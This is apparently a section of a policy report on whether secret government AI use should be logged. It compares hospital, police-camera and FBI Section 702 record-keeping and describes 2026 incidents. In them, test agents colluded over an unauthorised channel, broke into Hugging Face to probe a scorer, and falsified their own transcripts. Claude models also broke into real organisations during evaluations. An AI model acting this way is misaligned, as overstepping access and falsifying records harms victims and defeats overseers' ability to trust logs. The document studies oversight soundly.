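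### Bodies that already oversee secret work

Defenders of an exemption can also say that intelligence agencies and the armed forces already have plenty of supervisors. These have security clearances and legal powers, so a new AI regulator would only add another group of people who know the secrets. The main American bodies are:

| Body | What it may demand to see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general, watchdogs inside each agency | The agency's records, and documents from contractors by subpoena | The defence secretary and the heads of intelligence agencies can block some investigations for security reasons, but Congress must be told |
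| House and Senate intelligence committees | Information about intelligence activities, on which agencies must keep them "fully and currently informed" | Agencies may protect exceptionally sensitive sources and methods; the president can limit notice of some covert actions to eight leaders of Congress |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The facts behind an application for surveillance, and the rules for collecting and searching some data | Only surveillance that the law places before it |
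| Agency and military lawyers | Information they need to advise on whether an operation is legal | They work for the organisation they advise |

The armed services committees oversee military operations more generally and can ask for documents and call witnesses. Together, these bodies could review a log without showing it to the public or to OpenAI. That is a strong argument against giving a copy to a newly created regulator or to the vendor.

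Existing oversight is a poor argument for having no log, because a right to demand records is of little use if none exist. If an inspector general heard that an analyst had used a model to collect information about a senator's staff, she could ask for every prompt he had typed. If the agency had saved them, she might have an answer that afternoon. Otherwise she would have to interview the analyst and his colleagues and search for whatever files he had kept. The surveillance court might never hear the case if the analyst had used commercially bought data instead of intercepted messages.

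Congress has already required records for one kind of secret search. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, which also picks up messages from Americans who write to them. A 2018 law required the agencies to record each term they use to search that data for an American. The searches stay classified and don't need a technology company's approval. An agency that gave a model the same data would presumably still have to record such searches, but the rule wouldn't cover the rest of its conversation with the model.

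## Whether keeping records deters or detects misuse

Records may deter misuse, or they may help investigators detect it in time to stop it or punish it, and either can happen without the other. A notice that the computer logs everything might deter people even if the logging has stopped working. If staff assume that no one reads the logs, even a perfect log might deter nobody.

The most useful experiments on deterrence involve hospital staff and police officers. FBI searches of intelligence data are more like secret AI use, but no randomised trial has tested the effect of recording them. The best evidence on detection comes from AI companies, which in 2026 had to search their own logs for break-ins that their models had committed.

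### Hospital staff who opened the wrong files

Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, studied snooping at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the hospital's monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they weren't treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them that night and did not contact the other 225. The email told staff that the hospital had identified them as opening a patient's record for no known work purpose, and that this was a privacy violation.

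Only 4 of the 219 people who got the email (2%) did it again by the end of July. Among those who got no email, 90 (40%) did it again, 326 times in all. In 313 of those cases they went back to the same patient's file, so most were apparently curious about one particular person.

This very large effect came from the warning rather than the log, because the hospital was recording both groups. Two in five of the people it recorded without warning kept breaking the rule. The trial can't show how many other staff the monitoring had already discouraged, since it had no unrecorded group and included only people who had broken the rule at least once. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over, but a nurse who got the email could reasonably have feared for her job.

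The result also calls for caution because the study covered only one hospital and Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells software for detecting this kind of snooping. The paper also describes the trial as "nonrandomized" but states that the hospital picked the recipients at random. If it picked them some other way, the two groups may have differed from the start, though only an odd choice of recipients would produce a gap between 2% and 40%.

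An intelligence agency could easily copy the hospital's warning email, but it would find it harder to decide when to send one. The hospital could check each member of staff against the list of people treating the patient. An agency has no such list that a computer could use to check whether an analyst has a good reason to ask a model about a senator's aide. It could create something similar by requiring analysts to enter a case number before they asked about a named person. The agency would also have to want the snooping to stop, as the hospital did, and a minister who had ordered the searches would be unlikely to warn the analyst.

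### Police officers with cameras

Many police forces bought body cameras hoping that officers would use less force if they knew they were being filmed. In the first randomised trial, in the small Californian city of Rialto, officers used force about half as often on shifts with cameras as on those without. Larger trials have mostly been disappointing.

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) describes the largest trial, run with the police department in Washington, DC. The trial randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, then followed both groups for at least seven months. Officers with cameras each uploaded about 665 videos a year, compared with 14 for those without.

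Officers with and without cameras hardly differed in anything else. Cameras led to an estimated 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 100 fewer to 245 more. Officers with cameras also received slightly more complaints from the public, but that difference could easily be due to chance too.

Yokum and colleagues considered why the trial might have missed a real effect. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, so the cameras might have improved everyone's behaviour, but neither group used less force than before the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones and street cameras might already have been restraining officers, but the body cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer people are filming. However, the figures on force came from the officers' own reports,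 so the trial would have missed any change in unreported force.

Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, thought the answer might lie in who controls the switch. They combined ten trials involving 2,122 officers in eight police departments, which had randomly assigned 4,915 shifts to have cameras or not. On average the cameras made no difference to the use of force. But the departments had followed the instructions very differently, and the results varied with how much choice officers had:

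| When officers recorded | Sites | Officers | Force on camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every encounter, with hardly any exceptions | 3 | 160 | 37% lower |
| When they chose to, on camera shifts only | 3 | 315 | 71% higher |
| When they chose to, on all shifts | 4 | 1,647 | No difference |

The evidence that recording works if nobody can switch it off is weak. The 37% reduction comes from only 160 officers, 45 of them at two very small sites. The departments that gave officers a choice were not picked at random, so the strict departments may have been better run in other ways. In Washington, officers recorded almost everything they were supposed to and still used as much force as their colleagues.

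Ariel and colleagues suspect that the 71% increase occurred because officers turned their cameras on when an encounter was already getting tense, which provoked the suspect further. Officers may also have reported force more fully when they knew there was a video. Either way, a log that the user can switch on and off is a poor idea, if only because it will have gaps where an investigator needs evidence.

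A government chatbot can log every prompt automatically, so an official who wanted to avoid the log would have to use something else. Misusing the chatbot would probably also be more like snooping on a patient than like fighting during an arrest. A police officer may use force within a second or two, without thinking about the camera, but an official who asks a model to compile a file on a journalist has time to consider who might read the prompt. This is a reason to expect a log to deter officials better than cameras deterred the police in Washington. However, the hospital's staff also had time to think, and 40% of those who heard nothing after snooping did it again.

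### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. Investigators had to work out from a very large log what had happened and why, much as they would if a person had misused a model.

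OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three researchers found in six days at OpenAI's offices, using about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

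The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, so the researchers could also look into motive. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their test worked, not to steal the answers. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced much of the trouble to tasks that may have been impossible. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also reviewed stored reasoning from training and found that the model behind most of the attack had increasingly probed off-limits systems during one training run.

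A metadata log would have shown that many agents were very active that week, but not what they were trying to do. OpenAI might therefore have fixed its security without noticing the impossible tasks.

The record still had gaps. Individual actions had no timestamps, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

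Some of the agents had also tampered with the record. They expected, apparently wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, so they researched how to falsify the transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts misreported some of the agent's actions. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. It found no agent that had successfully altered its log after the fact, but it couldn't rule this out. The expectation of review therefore led these agents to tamper with the record rather than deterring them from cheating, and a log that an agent can write to is weak evidence about that agent.

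No human team could have read all this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to search them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. It mistakenly left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and its summary of one agent's plainly malicious act made the act look harmless. METR didn't catch the model lying but admits that it might have missed a lie. Having models from different developers check each other, as Davidson suggests, would have been useful here.

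### Warnings that OpenAI didn't act on

The logs were much less useful before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs of trouble. OpenAI's report gives the dates:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
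- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and to the agents' messages, and decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an internal service failed, another alert led staff to discover that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, made some fixes and restarted hacking tests on 7 July.
- On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
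- On 19 July, a further alert started an investigation. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords or similar credentials among files its agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the break-in, and the victim's help, to connect the break-in to its own agents. It had known for weeks that agents were misbehaving in the same test. According to its report, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't understand in early July how significant the agents' messages were.

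A law requiring OpenAI to keep logs would have made no difference here, because the company already had logs and alerts. Its staff had also identified the right test on 27 June, but the company had no rule about what to do next. If a legislature requires companies to keep records but not to act on them, the records may document a disaster that the legislature might have prevented.

OpenAI has since set itself stricter rules. Automated monitors check the agents' reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the on-call staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after the break-in, when it knew what to look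 for, and it had already received several alerts that it didn't act on.

METR can't settle this question because its review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly every transcript it read dated from 7 July or later. The outside researchers could therefore establish very little about the people who should have stopped the agents, although they could establish a great deal about the agents themselves.

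### Break-ins that Anthropic hadn't noticed

Anthropic's logs contained evidence of break-ins for months before anyone looked. After OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that the review began on 23 July with 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April.

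In the worst of these incidents, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 computers outside the test. Claude had been wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and it mostly assumed its targets were part of the exercise. Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

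The evidence had existed for about three months, and finding it took about a day once someone had a reason to search. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time, or reviewing them more thoroughly, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic had also wrongly left a batch of transcripts out of the first search, which it discovered in August while collecting transcripts for METR. SecurityWeek reported that this batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had not noticed the break-in for about seven months, and might not have found it without an outside reviewer to prepare for.

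Short retention periods work only if someone reviews the records before they are deleted. If Anthropic had deleted its test records after 30 days, the minimum it sets for its customers' use of Covered Models, it would have lost the evidence from January and April before it started looking. The EU's six-month minimum would also have allowed it to delete the January transcripts by August.

After the fourth discovery, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and, according to SecurityWeek, nothing else as serious. The scan's success in catching all four is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about them, and both stages might have missed an unfamiliar kind of break-in.

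Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that advises companies on such incidents, cautioned that July's disclosures by two companies in nine days don't establish a pattern for the industry. But the incidents show that a developer with complete records, full access to them and a strong incentive to avoid embarrassment can still fail to check them.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Misuse is hard to find even when someone looks, because nearly all use is innocent. Suppose an agency logs a million sessions in a year, and 100 of them involve misuse. It runs them through a filter that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The reviewers would receive 90 of the 100 bad sessions, along with about 10,000 false alarms from the other 999,900.

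Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, and would probably be less attentive by the end. The reviewer would also have read about 10,000 innocent sessions. People tend to overlook this loss of privacy when they say that only a machine will look at the logs.

The number of false alarms depends mostly on how often the filter is wrong about innocent sessions, because there are so many of them. Cutting that error rate, or adding another check, helps far more than catching the last ten cases:

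| Method | Real cases found, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original filter | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| A filter that wrongly flags only 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| The original filter, then a second check with the same error rates | 81 | About 100 | 45% |

The last row shows the approach Anthropic attempted with its 481 million transcripts. Its figures are calculated as if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Two models from the same developer might wrongly flag the same harmless prompt, or miss the same harmful one, and then the second check would add much less than the table shows.

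All these figures also depend on the filter's designers knowing what misuse looks like. An attempt to write malware has recognisable features, but an official who uses a model to summarise a political opponent's public statements may type exactly the same words as a colleague preparing the minister for a debate. The filter might catch far fewer than 90% of cases of that kind of abuse, and nobody would know, because the agency would see only the cases the filter had caught.

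### What a random sample can find

Reading a random sample of sessions avoids relying on a filter. If 0.1% of sessions involve misuse, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random sessions has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of finding at least one case, provided that she recognises it. With 3,000 sessions, the chance rises to about 95%.

Random sampling works badly when misuse is rarer. In the agency with 100 bad sessions in a million, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. In Anthropic's first review, the three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, so someone who had read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six.

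Sampling is better for finding out how common misuse is than for catching the people responsible. If an inspector reads a few thousand sessions that the filter passed as innocent and finds several cases of misuse, she learns that the filter is failing. But if she picks 1,000 sessions from a million, an official who misuses a model once has only a one in a thousand chance of having that session read. If he does it 50 times, the chance that she reads at least one of those sessions is still only about 5%. He might reasonably take that risk, unless the penalty was severe or he did not know how small the sample was.

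A tip greatly improves the odds of detecting misuse. Suppose a colleague reports an analyst who has had 400 sessions with a model, 20 of which were improper. An inspector who reads 50 of the 400 at random has a better than 90% chance of finding at least one improper session, and she could read all 400 in a week. She doesn't need a filter or access to anyone else's records, but the analyst's sessions must have been logged and a colleague must be willing to report them.

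## What an exemption does to accountability and deterrence

If the analyst's agency didn't have to log his sessions, an inspector who followed up the colleague's tip would have no logs to read. The analyst would probably know that, and could take it into account when deciding whether to break the rules.

### When misuse pays

A simple model shows how much an exemption might change his decision. He suffers only if the agency records what he did, somebody reviews the record, and the agency then punishes him. His expected penalty is:

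chance of recording × chance of review × chance of punishment × penalty

Each chance assumes the previous step has happened. If the expected penalty is greater than what he would gain, he has a reason to behave.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agency records 90% of sessions, reviews 20% of those and punishes half of the misuse it reviews. If punishment means losing a career the analyst values at 100 units, his expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 9, so misuse that gains him 5 isn't worth the risk.

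Now suppose he can also use a tool that falls under a security exemption and records only 10% of sessions. The total chance of punishment drops from 0.09 to 0.01, and the expected penalty from 9 to 1. Misuse would leave him 4 ahead, so he benefits from it unless the burden of switching tools is at least 4. The burden might be that large if the exempt tool is in a guarded building and requires another security clearance. If the tool is another icon on the same screen, the burden is almost zero.

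An exemption can do this even if it covers very little of an agency's work. If 200 of an agency's 10,000 staff had the exempt tool, the agency could truthfully report that 98% of its staff use only logged tools, and the average expected penalty would be 8.84, hardly less than before. But the expected penalty for those 200 people would be 1. They would also tend to be the people with access to intercepted messages or targeting software, whose misuse could do the most harm. Doubling the rate of review on the logged tools would raise everyone else's expected penalty to 18 and leave theirs at 1.

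An exemption from review would weaken deterrence about as much as an exemption from recording. If the agency logged 90% of sessions but reviewed only 2% of the logs, the expected penalty would be 0.9. But unless the agency had deleted the logs, an inspector who received a tip could still read them, as could the next government, and the analyst would have to worry about both.

This model of deterrence leaves out a lot. Many officials wouldn't misuse an AI system even if nobody could catch them. Others break rules because they misunderstand them, and a penalty can't deter someone who thinks he is complying. The analyst also acts on his own guess at the chances of being caught and punished, which may be far from the true ones. If a minister ordered the misuse, the chance of punishment inside the agency may be close to zero however good the logs are, and only a court, a legislature or a later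 government could raise it. The model also doesn't account for officials who avoid lawful work because they fear making a mistake.

### Four cases at the edge of an exemption

The cost of switching depends largely on where the exemption ends, which is often unclear.

A defence ministry might use an AI payroll assistant to answer questions about salaries and allowances. An exemption based on the user would cover the assistant, because the user is the ministry. An exemption based on purpose, like the EU's, arguably would not, since paying people is ordinary administration, although the ministry could reply that fighting depends on paying soldiers. The data is somewhat sensitive, because a jump in combat allowances might reveal that a unit is about to deploy. That justifies keeping the log inside the ministry, but having no log would mostly help anyone who wanted to use the assistant for fraud.

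An intelligence agency might lend border police a tool that searches travellers' data. Under Recital 24 of the AI Act, a system built for national security falls under the Act once someone uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily, and the borrower must make it comply. But the agency may have built the tool without logging and may refuse to let a civilian regulator inspect it. Border officers might prefer the borrowed tool for that reason, and could easily switch to it. The agency should lend the tool only if the border police's sessions can be logged separately.

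A contractor might use one model both to design bridges and to plan repairs to a secret radar. If the exemption depended on purpose, somebody would have to label each session. An engineer who could choose the label could hide a session by calling it secret, much as police officers who could choose when their cameras recorded could leave gaps in the record. Separate accounts would work better, with the exempt one open only to staff on the radar project.

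The exemption is hardest to defend for a developer's internal work on a classified project. Suppose the developer's engineers use an unreleased model to help them train a version for an intelligence agency. The developer is both the user and the record-keeper, and most of its staff lack the clearance to inspect the project. Davidson and his co-authors fear that someone could build a secret loyalty into a model during this kind of work. The agency will have to trust the finished model, so it too has a strong interest in a record of how the engineers made it.

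### What the FBI had to record

The best evidence on records inside secret work comes from the FBI. Agencies collect foreigners' messages under Section 702, and the FBI searches its share of them for information about Americans. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, describes how the rules on these searches developed.

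In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's repeated improper searches, and its poor records of them, violated the law and the Constitution. The CIA and the NSA already made their staff write down why they expected a search for an American to produce foreign intelligence, but the FBI didn't. It introduced such a rule in 2019, but let staff pick a reason from a menu. The court doubted this was enough, and from autumn 2021 staff had to write their own explanation.

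Some staff still found ways to read the results without entering a reason. Auditors noticed, and in September 2023 the FBI changed its systems to require the reason before the search instead of after it. An April 2024 law made this compulsory. Each time the FBI searches for an American, it must record the search term, the date, who ran the search and the facts that justify it. A supervisor or lawyer must approve the search first, except in emergencies, and the Justice Department had to audit every such search within 180 days.

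The auditors are lawyers in the department's National Security Division. They can't open the FBI's systems, so every week the FBI sends them logs of its searches, and they question staff about anything unclear. In 2020 and 2021 the department reported searches for people arrested in the summer 2020 protests, for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and for members of Congress. The staff responsible had no specific reason to expect foreign intelligence about these people. With a tool for running many searches at once, one bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

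Although these records were secret, they let officials outside the FBI discover its violations. But they didn't stop the FBI from committing them. The auditors noticed the violations increasing from about 2016, and the court was still complaining in September 2021.

Labelling was a particular weakness. Staff had to mark whether each search was for an American, since only searches for Americans received the extra protection. In 2021 the auditors found more than 60,000 searches with labelling errors, and in over 90% of them a search for an American was marked as a search for someone else. Many were mistakes in large batches, but one employee later mislabelled a search deliberately to avoid writing a reason. The contractor's engineer could deliberately mislabel a secret project in the same way.

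### How much of the decline is real

The number of searches for Americans has since fallen sharply. The table's figures up to 2024 come from the inspector general's report, and the latest comes from Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), which cites an FBI letter to Congress.

| Twelve months to November | Searches for Americans | What affected the number |
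|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Huge batches of searches in one investigation of foreign hackers |
| 2022 | 119,383 | New default, from mid-2021, that left Section 702 data out of searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers' approval for every batch, from September |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyers' approval for every search for an American, from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Logging of a filter that the FBI had not previously counted |

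Part of the apparent decline comes from a change in counting. The table's lower figures count each search term once, however many times staff ran it. A wiki article, *FBI Section 702 query violations*, gives older official figures of 3.4 million searches for 2021 and about 204,000 for 2022. That is a fall of 94%, compared with 96% on the new count, so the new method didn't create the decline. But comparing the old 3.4 million with the new 5,518 would exaggerate it.

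The hacking investigation also makes 2021 a misleading baseline, but the recorded number still fell by more than 99% from 2020 to 2024.

Fear of punishment probably had little to do with the largest fall. Before mid-2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in a search unless the user excluded it, so staff often searched Americans' messages by accident, without knowing they were breaking a rule. Changing the default stopped most of these searches, which was a gain for privacy.

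Among the searches that auditors reviewed, the share that failed the legal test also fell, from about 9.4% in 2021 to less than 1% after the 2024 law. In the year from April 2024, the auditors read 9,089 searches labelled as being for Americans, including repeats. They found that 127 broke the rules, including 68 that failed the legal test. More than half of those 68 were typing errors, because misspelling a name means searching for the wrong person. Staff had too little evidence to justify another 18.

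The inspector general relied on the auditors' legal judgements and didn't check individual searches. The review also covered only one year under the new law, and the inspector general declined to conclude that the FBI's problems were over.

### The filter that the FBI didn't count

Around August 2024, the auditors learned of a filter in the FBI's main search system. An employee looking at a foreign target's communications could pick one person from a list of those who had been in touch with the target, and read only the messages involving that person. If he picked an American, he had in effect searched for an American. But the system didn't require him to give a reason or get a lawyer's approval, and it kept no record of his choice.

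The auditors decided that each use of the filter was a search and told the surveillance court. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, changed it so that it logged every use, and restored it later that year.

Nobody can now say how many earlier searches there were or how many were improper. The auditors thought most of them would probably have met the legal test, since each one narrowed a search the employee had already run. The Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, considers the episode a systematic violation of the 2024 law. Both could be right, because a search can have a good reason and still break the rule that requires staff to write the reason down.

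The filter also makes the official figures less certain. Just Security, a website on national security law, points out that the figures include only known searches, so the true total and compliance rate for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. If staff had always used the filter at about the same rate, the downward trend would still be accurate. But they may have used it more as ordinary searches began to require forms and lawyers, in which case part of the fall in 2024 would not be real. The rise in 2025 might include searches that the FBI had only just begun to count.

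The problem may extend beyond the FBI. An opinion article in Homeland Security News Wire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, cites press reports that a ruling in 2026 criticised unlogged filters at the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. It contrasts that criticism with FBI director Kash Patel's claim that the bureau's searches are "over 99 percent compliant". *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) reports that the court issued the ruling on 17 March and that it was still secret in mid-November, two months after the legal deadline for declassifying it.

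The filter was in effect a small, accidental exemption in a system that otherwise kept good records. An AI agent could create a much larger one. An analyst might ask it to summarise a foreign official's contacts, and the agent might run hundreds of searches, some of them for Americans, without the analyst typing any names. A law that required a record of every "search" would have to specify whether the agent's searches counted.

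### Few punishments and some fear

The FBI has punished very few people for improper searches. In June 2023 it introduced escalating penalties for negligence, starting with suspension from the system and retraining for a first offence. By November 2024 it had judged more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. It referred one other employee for investigation of possible deliberate or reckless misconduct over unapproved searches relating to journalists.

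In the model, a chance of punishment below 1% would make the expected penalty tiny. But most of the 800 cases were honest mistakes, so the chance of punishment for deliberate abuse may be much higher. Staff also seem to have feared the penalties more than the figures justify. Several people told the inspector general that colleagues talked about "FISA jail", after the initials of the surveillance law. None of the interviewees admitted to being reluctant to search themselves.

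Some FBI and Justice Department officials worry that this fear, along with the paperwork, now stops staff from running searches they should run, and that the FBI could miss a threat. Nobody has studied whether that has happened. Searches fell from 57,094 to 5,518 in a year, but staff may have given up only pointless searches or some useful ones too.

The FBI also keeps an incomplete record of its most sensitive decisions. Its deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists, but the FBI records only the requests he approves. A refused request might be the best evidence that somebody had tried to misuse the system. The inspector general recommended recording refusals too and suggested that a spreadsheet would be enough. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy.

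### Section 702 after its expiry

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. The House had failed to pass a short extension the day before, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. The agencies can keep collecting messages until March 2027 under orders the surveillance court had already approved. Those orders come with search procedures, so the FBI presumably still has to record its searches.

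Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* describes a renewal bill that the House passed in April and the Senate refused to take up in June, by 52 votes to 47. The bill would require the office of the Director of National Intelligence to review every FBI search for an American each month, and would make knowingly breaking the search rules a crime. In the model, these changes would raise the penalty and the chance of review, but they would do nothing about searches that the system failed to record.

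Congress had not renewed the law by the second half of November. The Trump administration and some senior Democrats want to renew it before January, when a Democratic majority takes over and would probably demand warrants for searches about Americans, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). A coalition of civil liberties groups opposes attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, the groups argue that reform is more urgent because AI has made it cheap to compile and analyse Americans' data.

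### What outsiders can learn without logs

In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) use his example to argue that secret facts often leave traces in public data. They looked for signs of government AI use in documents that governments publish.

The study covered 3,068 documents from four American sources and six Chinese ones. The American sources included a US Army journal and news from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Chinese ones included the internet regulator and the armed forces' newspaper. The documents dated from 2021, before chatbots were widely available, and from 2024 to April 2026. A commercial program called Pangram estimated how much of each document an AI had written.

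Pangram detected almost no AI text in the 2021 documents. By 2026 the average share was about 7% in the Chinese sources and 5% in the American ones, and four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on AI, had one of the highest shares among the Chinese sources, at 13%, and the Army journal had 10%. Documents from the White House science office showed no signal, but only five of them were from 2026.

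The near-zero result for 2021 suggests that Pangram doesn't often mistake official prose for AI text. But writers can disguise AI text, few independent researchers have tested Pangram on Chinese, and differences in style make the two countries hard to compare. Pangram's maker also helped to fund the study.

Even a perfect detector would show only that someone had used AI to write a document for publication. It would detect that an Army officer had a chatbot polish an essay, but not that an analyst used one to choose targets. Atkinson and O'Bryan propose running the test monthly and investigating any change, for example through purchasing records or interviews.

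Forethought suggests a watchdog that would automatically track executive orders, agency directives, purchases, emergency declarations and decisions to reclassify documents. It might detect that an intelligence agency had bought a model, or that a rule about the model's use was no longer public. Forethought accepts that this monitoring would be hardest in classified work, where it might matter most. Outsiders would still depend on leaks and whistleblowers to learn what anyone had asked the model to do.

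### Explanation, checking and consequences

An exemption from recording would leave officials' duty to explain themselves mostly intact. A congressional committee could still summon the head of an agency and ask how it uses AI. But the answers would be worse, because people forget. FBI staff generally don't have to write down their reasons for searching for foreigners, and may not remember them when auditors ask weeks or months later. At least one FBI office now requires written reasons for every search. Its staff told the inspector general that they appreciated the "top cover", since a note made at the time protects an honest agent against a later accusation.

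An exemption would do the most damage to the ability to check how agencies use AI. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), written testimony to Congress for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that secrecy can hide an AI system's errors and illegal uses from courts, independent auditors and the people affected. Secrecy already limits what the public can check about the FBI. The American Prospect (2026) notes that the evidence for the FBI's improvement comes from the FBI, the Justice Department and the Director of National Intelligence. But auditors and judges with clearances can examine the FBI's logs, which is how they discovered so many violations. If the FBI had been exempt from recording, they too would have had to rely on its own account.

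Spying on a senator would still be illegal under an exemption from logging, but the chance of punishment would depend on what other evidence the abuse left. An air strike on the wrong house leaves ruins and witnesses, so investigators could start from the damage. An analyst who compiled a secret file on a senator's staff might leave no trace outside the agency. His superiors could still dismiss him on a colleague's word, but a fair disciplinary panel would want to see what he had typed, and that record might not exist.

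## Ways to record classified use while keeping it secret

Lawmakers who want a secret record of what an analyst types have to decide who holds it, who may read it, and what the public eventually learns. Several options lie between publishing the log and not keeping one, and most can be combined.

| Arrangement | Who holds the log | Who reads it | What it protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
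| Log stays on the classified network | The agency using the model | The agency's own inspectors | Secrets, since nothing leaves the network | The agency alters or deletes it |
| Separate custodian | Another government body | Whoever the law names | The evidence, if the agency wants it gone | Hackers have a second target, or the custodian isn't independent |
| Cleared reviewers | The agency or a custodian | Auditors or committee staff with clearances | Secrecy and outside scrutiny | There are too few reviewers, or the agency controls what they see |
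| Automated flags | The agency or a custodian | A program reads everything; a court or committee reads what it flags | The privacy of most sessions | The program misses abuse, or nobody acts on a flag |
| Access after a trigger | The agency or a custodian | Investigators, after a complaint or court order | Staff, from routine surveillance | Nobody complains until the log is gone |
| Delayed declassification | The agency, then an archive | The public, years later | Current operations | The release comes too late or never |
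| Public totals | The agency | The public sees only counts | The content of every session | The count leaves some uses out |

### Where the log is kept

The simplest option is to leave the log on the network where the analyst works. The agency's inspector general can read it there, and no secret material has to leave the network. But the agency's administrators control the machines, so an inspector who finds no sign of abuse can't be sure that nobody deleted the evidence.

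An agency would find it harder to delete its AI logs secretly if another agency kept a copy. As an analyst worked, his computer could encrypt each session and send a copy to the other agency's records office. His own agency couldn't delete that copy, and if only the inspector general had the key, the records office couldn't read it. A foreign spy would need both the copy and the key to read the archive. But if the key were lost, the whole archive would be unreadable.

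The custodian may also be less independent than it looks, because the records office and the inspector general might both answer to the same president. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in one night. A custodian that answered to Congress or the courts would be harder for a president to control, but intelligence agencies would strongly resist sending their prompts outside the executive branch.

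### Who may open it

Reviewers with security clearances can read the log without making it public. Justice Department lawyers audit the FBI's searches this way, although they work from logs the FBI sends them. Reviewers with access to the original log could check that their copy was complete, but they would often still depend on the agency for explanations. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but their staff do, and the executive branch decides who gets one.

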